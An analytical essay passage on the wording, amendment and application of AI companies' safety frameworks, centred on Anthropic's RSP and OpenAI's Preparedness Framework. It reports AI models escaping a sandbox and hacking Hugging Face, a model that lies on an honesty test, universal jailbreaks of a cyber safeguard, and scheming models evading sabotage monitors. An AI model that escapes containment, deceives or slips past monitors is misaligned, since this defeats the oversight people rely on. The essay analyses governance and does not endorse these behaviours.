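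Better wording would have solved only part of this problem. Suppose the threshold had been that novices with the model complete a set laboratory task at least twice as often as novices without it. The all-knowing reader could say at once whether the threshold had been met, but Anthropic would still need to run a trial, and would still get the result too late. A criterion therefore has to pass a second test. An ordinary person with the named evidence has to be able to judge by the set date whether it has been met.

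If the evidence may be inconclusive, the criterion needs a default. Anthropic's was to apply the stronger protections whenever it couldn't rule out that a model needed them, and it did so for some models in May 2025. OpenAI did much the same in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level. It treated the model as High even though the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular tried it on.

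A default of this kind works while the burden of the protections is manageable. Anthropic says the burden of its ASL-3 protections was reasonable. Williams and Freund note that, under version 3.0, it still commits to maintaining at least those protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. If the required response were a long pause, the same default would oblige a company to stop on evidence that might mean nothing. The default also does little to persuade others, and Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty made for a weak case when it wanted other companies and governments to act.

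### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's framework?

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a dispute in which the two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what one sentence meant. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Fortune (2026), and Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Because companies write their own frameworks, unclear wording in a framework makes the company's legal duty unclear.

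Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required, and had therefore probably broken the law. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the "safeguard guidelines" column in the framework's table of requirements calls for protection against misalignment during "large-scale internal deployment". This means protection against a model that works against the company's wishes while its staff are using it. That column doesn't mention autonomy, but the neighbouring column describes the risk that a model could compromise OpenAI's oversight "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning an ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

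The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, so that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers the requirement. OpenAI said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to make it more explicit in later versions. It told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

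A second table in the framework gives OpenAI some support because it connects misalignment with autonomy. It lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in any tracked category. But that rule would still have a purpose under The Midas Project's stricter reading, because it also covers biology, where a High rating alone triggers no misalignment safeguards. The stricter reading seems more natural, since people normally look for requirements in the column that lists them.

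Several critics went further and denied that there was any ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said so on X, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. However, by September 2025, months before the dispute, the public post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High cyber capabilities would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, with a footnote saying that long-range autonomy might be needed as well. This supports OpenAI's position that the wording was ambiguous, since a careful reader with no stake in the dispute had found it so. But OpenAI said in February that it had "recently realized" the problem, when it could have learned of it from the post in time to fix the text before the release.

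OpenAI's reading also made the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust test for. It relied instead on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. The same system card describes the model's performance in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Because OpenAI couldn't yet measure this capability well, the decision was left to its own experts.

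Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and does not appear to have announced a ruling since.

Another part of the table proved hard to apply in July, after two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of them seemed to have met the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by carrying out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets"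 when given only a general goal. Even someone who knew every step of the attack could not tell from this wording whether the strategy was novel enough, or Hugging Face hardened enough, to qualify.

SB 53 did not cover the incident, and OpenAI then asked California to extend the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed wording, which would cover AI behaviour that could get past another organisation's security "and compromise the third party's confidential information". This is clearer than "novel" or "hardened", but the "and" means both conditions must be met. A model that broke into a hospital and shut down its servers without reading a file would apparently fall outside the definition. People who draft a criterion just after an incident tend to describe that incident, so they need to test the wording on others.

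### When does a promise apply?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports for all new significant public releases, but it released this model without a model card, the short report that normally describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental, and that one would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a card in mid-April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

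The White House text made no exception for experimental releases, and members of the public could already use the model, so Google's critics had the stronger case on whether the promise applied. Their case that Google was late was weaker, because the text set no deadline. A promise to publish "within 14 days of the first day on which anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the company calls the release" would have settled both points. Google would have missed that deadline but met a 30-day one.

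A similar argument arose in February 2026 over Google's promise, in its safety framework, to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model. Google could have made the underlying model irrelevant by tying its promise to test scores, such as a rise of ten points on any of five listed tests.

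A numerical threshold doesn't help if the company can dispute what it applies to. xAI's framework of August 2025 had an unusually clear rule, under which the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on a computer than when it chats. Whoever is right about the danger, if xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it should have said so in the rule.

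### Had anyone proposed sharper criteria?

SaferAI, a group that grades these frameworks, has criticised vague wording across the industry. After Anthropic's admission, one participant in an online discussion asked for examples of people who had called the criteria too ambiguous in advance, and especially of people who had suggested clearer ones that looked good in hindsight. He knew of none, and thought that good criteria had been very hard to write. Another participant replied that writing them was the job of the companies building the technology, and that critics had no obligation to draft them.

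Early complaints are easy to find, but concrete alternatives are much rarer. A month after Anthropic's first policy, simeon_c (2023) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that such policies were built in a way that allowed "overselling while underdelivering", and objected to their underspecified risk thresholds. At least one commenter did suggest an alternative, in an early discussion of Anthropic's policy. Version 1.0 of the policy promised that states would be unable to steal a model's weights "without significant expense". The commenter suggested promising instead that a state would have to spend at least $X, and defining this as surviving an attack of a given size by a named independent group.

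The suggestion replaces a quantity nobody can observe, what a foreign intelligence service would have to spend, with a result anyone can check, whether a hired team got in. The company would also no longer be the judge. This is useful because outsiders otherwise have little evidence about a company's security. Zach Stein-Perlman, who scored AI companies on their safety practices, found it hard to capture the quality of their security with objective criteria based on public information.

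Filling in the blanks would still have been difficult, because the result depends heavily on who attacks, as OpenAI's tests of one of its cyber safeguards show. Its hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, single tricks that defeat the safeguard across many requests, and found six complete ones, or about one every 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about 10 hours. The two exercises had different set-ups and standards of success, and getting past a filter is not the same as stealing weights, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But a promise to withstand "100 hours of expert attack" could easily have passed with one team and failed with the other. States can also bribe or threaten employees, which a contractor can't lawfully do in a test.

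The suggested criterion would probably have worked better than Anthropic's wording for criminals and other moderately equipped attackers. Security against states might well have failed a serious test, since Anthropic now cites a RAND report saying that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". It would have been useful to learn that in 2023 rather than 2026. But the suggestion would not have helped with the zone of ambiguity, because it concerned the protections a dangerous model needs, and Anthropic had difficulty telling whether a model was dangerous.

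### Rewriting a commitment

OpenAI's requirement for misalignment safeguards is good practice material because it is now well known where it went wrong. In full, the requirement is for safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. To meet that standard, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk that a misaligned model escapes human control and does severe harm.

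The first step is to define the trigger, which has to specify whether long-range autonomy is necessary. OpenAI could have kept its intended meaning by naming a score on TerminalBench above which a model counts as autonomous. If OpenAI has no test that it trusts, leaving autonomy out is simpler. The rule should also cover models that OpenAI treats as High only as a precaution, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

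"Large-scale" needs a number, such as 100 employees. "Sufficiently minimize" is harder, because it describes a result that nobody can see. The rewriter has to pick a safeguard that people can inspect and a test that it can fail. One candidate is a monitor that can stop a model's actions before they take effect. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex was asynchronous, meaning that it reviewed actions afterwards, and the company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a full report on the safeguards. Then come a judge, a date and a default. With invented numbers, the result might be:

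> Before more than 100 employees can use a model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity for any reason, OpenAI will run all the model's actions on company systems through a monitor that can block them. An outside tester, named in advance, will first direct the model to attempt 200 acts of sabotage, and the monitor must block at least 190. OpenAI will publish the tester's signed result within 14 days. If there is no complete result by then, OpenAI has not met this commitment.

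GPT-5.3-Codex would have failed if more than 100 employees were using it, which seems very likely, and nobody would have needed to argue about the phrase "in conjunction with".

The new version is also narrower, because it covers only the kinds of sabotage a tester thinks of, while the original covered every way a model might escape control. A model might behave differently when it isn't following a tester's orders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* warns that a scheming model could misbehave so rarely that tests never catch it. The pass mark is also less reassuring than it looks. If the monitor misses 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a model that tries twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, although the blocked attempts should alert somebody.

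Under the rewrite, OpenAI would also have to build the monitor or break its promise, even if its engineers found that cutting the model off from sensitive systems was safer than monitoring it. The rewrite also sets a sharp cutoff between 100 and 101 employees, which the original did not.

OpenAI could recover some of what is lost by printing the original sentence above the new one as a statement of purpose. Readers would use the new, checkable sentence to judge whether the company had kept its word, and could use the original to argue that the check had become a bad one. Doing this for every line of a framework would be laborious. It matters most for lines that can stop a release or halt development, because a company has the most to gain there from a convenient reading.

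## How criteria get changed, and which changes are legitimate

A company that rewrites a commitment to make it clearer can make it easier to keep at the same time. An amendment is any change to a criterion or commitment after its first publication, and most criteria that last for years need amending. Goalpost-shifting means changing the standard of success after seeing or foreseeing the result, either without saying so or without a reason independent of the result.

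Anthropic's RSP is a good case for telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones because the record is unusually complete. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and keeps the old ones online with their dates. For each change, it helps to ask what Anthropic told people about it and whether the old rule already required something of the company when it was changed.

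### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

Version 1.0 included a promise to pause, with a narrow exception. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 October 2024. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company described its approach as "more flexible and nuanced" and said it still would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Success on the autonomy tasks would now only prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering ASL-3, because Anthropic had decided that the ability was less dangerous than it first thought. No model had yet triggered ASL-3, so Anthropic changed this rule before it had constrained any model.

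Anthropic changed other rules after they had begun to constrain it. It reviewed its first year under the policy and published four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the rules. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and version 2.0 lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In one area, its tests were not designed to guarantee a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, and version 2.0 replaced that margin with rough estimates. Anthropic argued that the short interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic was candid about the lapses. But it had failed to meet both rules before it relaxed them, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it would have relaxed them if it had been meeting them comfortably.

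Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause. In the text that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer put the world at serious risk by passing, or being about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest in persuading the US government to regulate. A careless competitor could now trigger the clause, whereas version 1.0 had required something close to a bad actor. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company considered the most notable changes in version 2.0, but omits the wider clause.

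In the next amendment, version 2.1 of 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. The promise had mattered in the early arguments about pausing. When Hubinger defended the policy in 2023, he cited it as a commitment to have conditions for halting after ASL-3 ready by the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic removed it about seven weeks before activating ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. It explained in the changelog that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its updates page includes the new promise but not the one it replaced.

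Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, and narrowed the range of insiders the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Previously the standard left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Now it left out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

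### Version 3.0 and its successors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment before it had forced the company to stop anything. Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem: if careful developers paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace. The company acknowledged in the introduction that this situation "has not yet arisen". But it could foresee trouble, because within about two years it might need the security that Karnofsky thought impossible without a long pause.

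Another rule changed in the same rewrite was much closer to constraining Anthropic. Under version 2.2, a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with one that a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

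Anthropic continued safety work tied to the old threshold. It had already promised to report on the sabotage risk of any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and version 3.0 added regular Risk Reports covering all its public models. However, it no longer had to make the affirmative case at the lower level.

Four smaller amendments followed within five months.

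| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI R&D threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Little change |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
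| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI R&D threshold; unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mostly looser |

The change in version 3.3 is hard to classify because a model could cross either the February threshold or the May one without crossing the other. The May text requires less severe consequences, covering weapons comparable to COVID-19 rather than "far beyond" it. But the model now has to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, when before it only had to help a competent team significantly.

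Anthropic changed the AI R&D threshold twice after February. In July, it decided that a doubled rate of progress would not count if AI had only made up for a slowdown with another cause. Suppose AI progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain per year (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently). Anthropic counts a doubled rate as two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Now suppose a chip shortage would have cut the annual gain to threefold, but AI research tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the overall pace is the same as before the shortage. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply stay steady. That reason is coherent, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach through acceleration. A model can also cross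 it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part was the AI R&D threshold, Anthropic had published three definitions of it in the nine months before it took effect.

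### Escape and competitor clauses

Under versions 1.0 and 2.0, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards in force unless a condition about its competitors released it. Under version 3.0, apart from the protections it promises to maintain regardless of others, Anthropic is bound only when a condition about its competitors is met. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI R&D threshold, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match them.

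This matters most when Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, which will be most of the time. The old clause kept the safeguards in place in that situation, whereas under the new one neither promise to delay applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Karnofsky acknowledges that these commitments mainly signal intentions, and thinks both their benefits and their drawbacks are fairly small. He argues that a promise to pause without proof that competitors are behaving well could bind the company to something very damaging that nobody thinks is wise.

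Other companies have similar clauses. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change to its safeguards, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Google presents many of the protections in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if other companies adopted them too.

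Each clause is reasonable on its own, since a lone company's restraint may achieve little. But together they can lead to a series of reductions. If one company drops its safeguards, a second can lower its own to just above that level, and a third can then cite both. OpenAI's conditions slow this down because each reduction has to be public and leave safeguards stronger than those of the previous company. Version 2.0 of the RSP required the company to acknowledge the risk but did not require its safeguards to stay above a competitor's.

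The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2026 that four companies had weakened earlier pledges. Williams and Freund had worried in the spring that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their pledges. The finding fits that worry but doesn't prove it came true, because the companies also had commercial reasons to loosen their pledges. It is also unclear from the count how many of the changes were goalpost-shifting, since a company can weaken a pledge openly and for a good reason.

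### What the policies were for

Whether dropping the pause betrayed the policy depends partly on what the policy was for. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, lists three goals:

1. Put pressure on companies to build protections urgently.
2. Try out practices that regulators could later require.
3. Work toward a shared understanding of the risks and how to reduce them.

He adds that many people criticised the policies at the time because they wrongly assumed that a voluntary pause was a goal too.

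METR's post from September 2023 partly supports Karnofsky. It gives three reasons for the policies: they would appeal to people with very different estimates of the risk, help developers decide which protections to prioritise, and give the world practice for stricter rules. The second and third are close to Karnofsky's first two goals. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Both METR's post and Karnofsky's Carnegie primer included sample wording for an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival outside the scheme was close to building more capable models.

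But pausing featured prominently in METR's description of the policies. One of the five key components it listed was whether a developer was "prepared to pause further capability improvements" until its protections caught up. METR wrote that for the most extreme capabilities, a policy might commit a company to an indefinite pause. It expected the policies to halt development when dangerous capabilities appeared, if the tests were accurate enough. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2023 that the policies were a chance to build wide agreement that pausing under certain conditions would be good. He now says he hoped this agreement would lead to regulation, which is a fair reading of his words.

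So the pause was part of the mechanism, even if nobody intended one. A landlord who charges a late fee wants the rent on time and may never want to collect the fee, but tenants would still notice if he abolished it. METR described the incentive similarly, saying that the policy committed a developer to succeed at its protective measures if it wanted to keep scaling. Karnofsky replies that the pressure never depended on ironclad commitments. In his experience, people at Anthropic worked toward ASL-3 mainly because everyone knew it was a public goal that the leadership supported, and the fear of embarrassment put enough pressure on them.

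His evidence comes from a target that Anthropic could reach. He acknowledges that the urgency disappeared when the company turned to the next level, where the requirements seemed out of reach. It's hard to know from one company whether embarrassment would have worked as well without the possibility of a pause.

### A first draft or a broken promise

Karnofsky sees the RSP as a first attempt at a new kind of document. Other projects he worked on changed almost beyond recognition, and he expected the same here. He says he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change. He thinks revising the policy should be hard enough to prevent careless changes, but that people should judge each revision by whether it is an improvement and not presume that loosening a commitment is wrong. He rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, because he spent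 a year getting version 3.0 through.

Karnofsky also thinks the old rules were doing harm. If finding that a model had crossed a threshold meant a ruinous pause, everyone involved had a reason to find that it had not. He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Keeping the old rules until the last moment would also have left staff working to two incompatible plans. He expects that if Anthropic had eventually invoked the escape clause, nobody would have been alarmed, and other companies would have learned that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient.

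Habryka and Mowshowitz see the commitment as a promise that other people relied on. Many who worried about AI saw the if-then structure as a compromise in which companies could go ahead for now because they had agreed to stop if their protections fell behind. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Everyone knew Anthropic could revise the text, but by his account, people who said this made the commitment weak were often dismissed or insulted. He argues that if the promise had depended on other companies making the same one, Anthropic could have written that.

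Mowshowitz particularly objects to treating the angry reaction as a further reason to avoid firm commitments, because the prospect of anger was what enforced them. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, before it had to break the old rule.

Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas conceded that much of the original text, and many statements by staff, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also said that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025. Yet version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), issued that May, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically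 dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Outsiders relied on that wording for nine more months while people inside the company were working to replace it.

Williams and Freund take a middle view. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, and they still think Anthropic failed to correct a widespread impression that the pause was binding. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause had already made the commitment conditional. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered more transparency in return, and they prefer the last of these options.

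The critics are probably right that Anthropic made a promise, in the ordinary sense. A company that publishes a commitment, repeats it for two years and lets its staff defend it in public can't expect people to treat it as provisional. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept it, but judging revisions only on their merits, as Karnofsky proposes, would leave promises with very little use. If a company loses nothing by changing a commitment, outsiders can learn from the commitment only what the company intends today. So it can be fair for a company to lose trust even when the change was correct.

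On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is some evidence for Karnofsky's claim that dropping the commitment did not mean going ahead regardless. The pause covers less than the 2023 promise, which extended to scaling as well as deployment. It also can't give outsiders what the promise offered, a way to know beforehand when Anthropic would stop. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The 2023 policy was an attempt to turn willingness into something like a requirement.

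### A test for amendments

METR asked in 2023 that changes to these policies not happen in a "rushed or opaque way". Version 3.0 took a year, so it was hardly rushed, but outsiders saw little of the process. A more specific test would ask five things of an amendment:

1. It has a date.
2. The company publishes it, with the reason, before it takes effect.
3. The old text stays available, with the differences marked.
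4. The reason would be just as good if the company were about to pass under the old standard.
5. For a set period, the company reports its results under both the old standard and the new one.

The first three let readers discover that a standard has changed. COMPare likewise accepted changed outcomes if researchers had declared the change. Anthropic's procedure includes most of this. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company records the differences and publishes the new version by the day it takes effect, which can mean no advance notice. The company has good habits elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives retired goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap in their original wording.

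The fourth condition is the hardest to check because it concerns motives. Outsiders can check whether the company gave its reason before it could tell what the result would be, and whether it also tightened rules when the same reasoning supported doing so. A company that loosens only the rules it is about to fail to meet deserves suspicion, even if each explanation sounds good.

The fifth makes motives matter less. If a company passes under both standards, the amendment was harmless. If it passes only under the new one, readers know that the amendment changed the result and can judge the reason for it. Anthropic could have said in one line that its 2024 evaluations were three days late under the old interval and on time under the new one. It published nearly all of that information. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report,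 including both revised thresholds, and such results would fit naturally there.

Companies often describe an amendment as a clarification. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that neither change in version 3.1 significantly altered the policy's substance, but wrote in its changelog that the new AI R&D definition involved "some substantive changes". A practical test is to apply the old and new wordings to the same set of past and imagined models. If any verdict differs, the change is an amendment and should meet all five conditions.

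Reporting twice has drawbacks. Old tests go out of date, and a company might write vaguer criteria from the start to avoid amending them later. A reasonable rule would require double reporting only when an amendment loosens a standard, and only for a year or so. If the company can no longer run the old test, it can explain why.

Version 2.2, which changed the insider rule in May 2025, easily meets the first and third conditions. Anthropic dated the change, explained it and published a marked-up comparison. The stated reason is also decent, because an argument about how biological attacks might happen doesn't depend on how good Anthropic's security was. But the company made the argument eight days before it had to meet the standard. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had understood the goal as stopping even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access, which he thinks was unrealistic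 in the time available. A strict reader of the earlier text might therefore have concluded that Anthropic was about to fail. The changelog doesn't give a result under the old wording, so the amendment fails the fifth condition, and there is real doubt about whether it meets the fourth.

The changes in version 3.0 have to be judged separately. Anthropic dated the new version, published it and kept the old text, but the changelog entry for this rewrite, the largest in the policy's history, is two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post. Williams and Freund could find no explanation in the new policy for why radiological and nuclear risks were removed, so that change fails on openness alone. Anthropic replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after saying it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed it. The company could have settled most doubts by continuing to report for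 a year whether each new model crossed the old threshold, but version 3.0 does not require this.

Dropping the pause commitment does better on the fourth condition than its critics might expect, because METR had raised the problem of careless competitors in 2023, long before Anthropic was near the relevant thresholds. But Karnofsky's other main reason, that the company could not meet the requirements in time, is a prediction of failure under the old standard. That can be a good reason to change a standard for the future, but the failure should still be recorded. Anthropic could have written that it did not expect to meet its 2023 commitment, was withdrawing it, and would accept a failing grade from anyone who had relied on it.

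## When the judges have a stake in the verdict

Somebody has to apply even a fixed criterion, and in AI governance that person usually cares about the answer. Anthropic decides whether its own models have crossed its thresholds. Many of the people who check those decisions have long argued that companies shouldn't make them. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how a stake in the outcome affects judgement, and a few have also tested whether people judge more fairly if they fix the standard first.

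### Fitting the standard to the candidate

In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess applicants for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated, and the researchers varied whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Participants credited men and women with the same strengths, but they tended to decide that the job required whichever strengths the man had. For example, they considered education more important when the educated applicant was a man. In a further experiment, participants committed to their hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared.

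Tierney, Hardy and colleagues did not find the original bias in a larger, pre-registered repeat of the study, which Uhlmann helped to run (*Creative destruction in science*). The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria people chose, and male evaluators favoured women. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 had predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. Attitudes may have changed in fifteen years, and some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study, since those who had taken part in similar research were more likely to favour women.

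The team did not repeat the experiment in which people committed to criteria first, so that remedy has not failed a replication. But the original evidence for it is one small experiment on a bias that later researchers couldn't find.

Ebersole's doctoral thesis, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, tested commitment on a different question, whether day care is worse for children than care at home. Parents and would-be parents read about studies that either assigned children at random or statistically matched similar ones. Participants who had made no commitment rejected the methods and findings of studies that contradicted their beliefs. This effect disappeared among participants who had to say which method they considered more valid before they saw any results. Ebersole had registered this prediction. His supervisor was Brian Nosek, whose organisation promotes pre-registration, so the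 people behind this evidence had a stake in it too.

Some participants believed that home care was better but used day care or planned to, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. Tierney and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that these participants still judged the studies by what they believed rather than what they hoped. This means there was no wishful thinking that committing to criteria first could have corrected. The result supports fixing criteria in advance to protect against the influence of strong prior beliefs, which nearly everyone in the dispute over Anthropic's policy has. It doesn't show whether fixing criteria would also help someone who stands to lose money.

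### Reading the evidence by side

A stake can distort how people read the evidence even when the criterion is clear. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a payment. If they failed, they had to accept the sum a judge had already chosen after reading the same file, and the delay cost both students money. Before they bargained, each student privately guessed the judge's figure and could earn a bonus for a close guess.

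Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file and others only afterwards. Among those who learned their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Their guesses about the judge's figure also differed by more, about $18,500 on average compared with about $6,900. The judge's figure was a clear criterion, since it was a number that already existed. The students still disagreed about it, even though disagreeing cost them money, because they had read the file as one side or the other.

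Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival explanations predict the data, gave most weight to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless judged their replication successful. A reader who had chosen the direction of the effect as the criterion would agree, but one who had chosen the Bayesian test would not. The bias is probably real, but smaller than the 1995 figures suggest.

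If so, fixing a criterion deals with only part of the problem. It stops people from redefining success, as the evaluators did in the police chief experiment, but it does much less about people who accept the definition and read the evidence in their own favour.

### When crossing a threshold is expensive

Companies' threshold decisions are open to both kinds of bias because the thresholds are often vague and the evidence is often inconclusive. Karnofsky felt pressure at Anthropic because crossing a higher threshold would have meant a ruinous pause with little public benefit. That gave people a reason to conclude both that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the protections were on course to be strong enough.

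Nobody has to lie for such pressure to matter. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a probability p that a model has crossed a threshold. Let M be the cost of missing a real crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. Declaring a crossing is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the assessor should declare a crossing whenever p is above 10%. Now suppose the company adopts a policy under which every declaration brings a long pause, and this makes a false alarm nine times as costly as before. The cutoff rises to 50%. An assessor who honestly puts the probability at 30% would have declared a crossing before the policy and won't do so after it. An outside reviewer who checked only the estimate of 30% would find nothing wrong.

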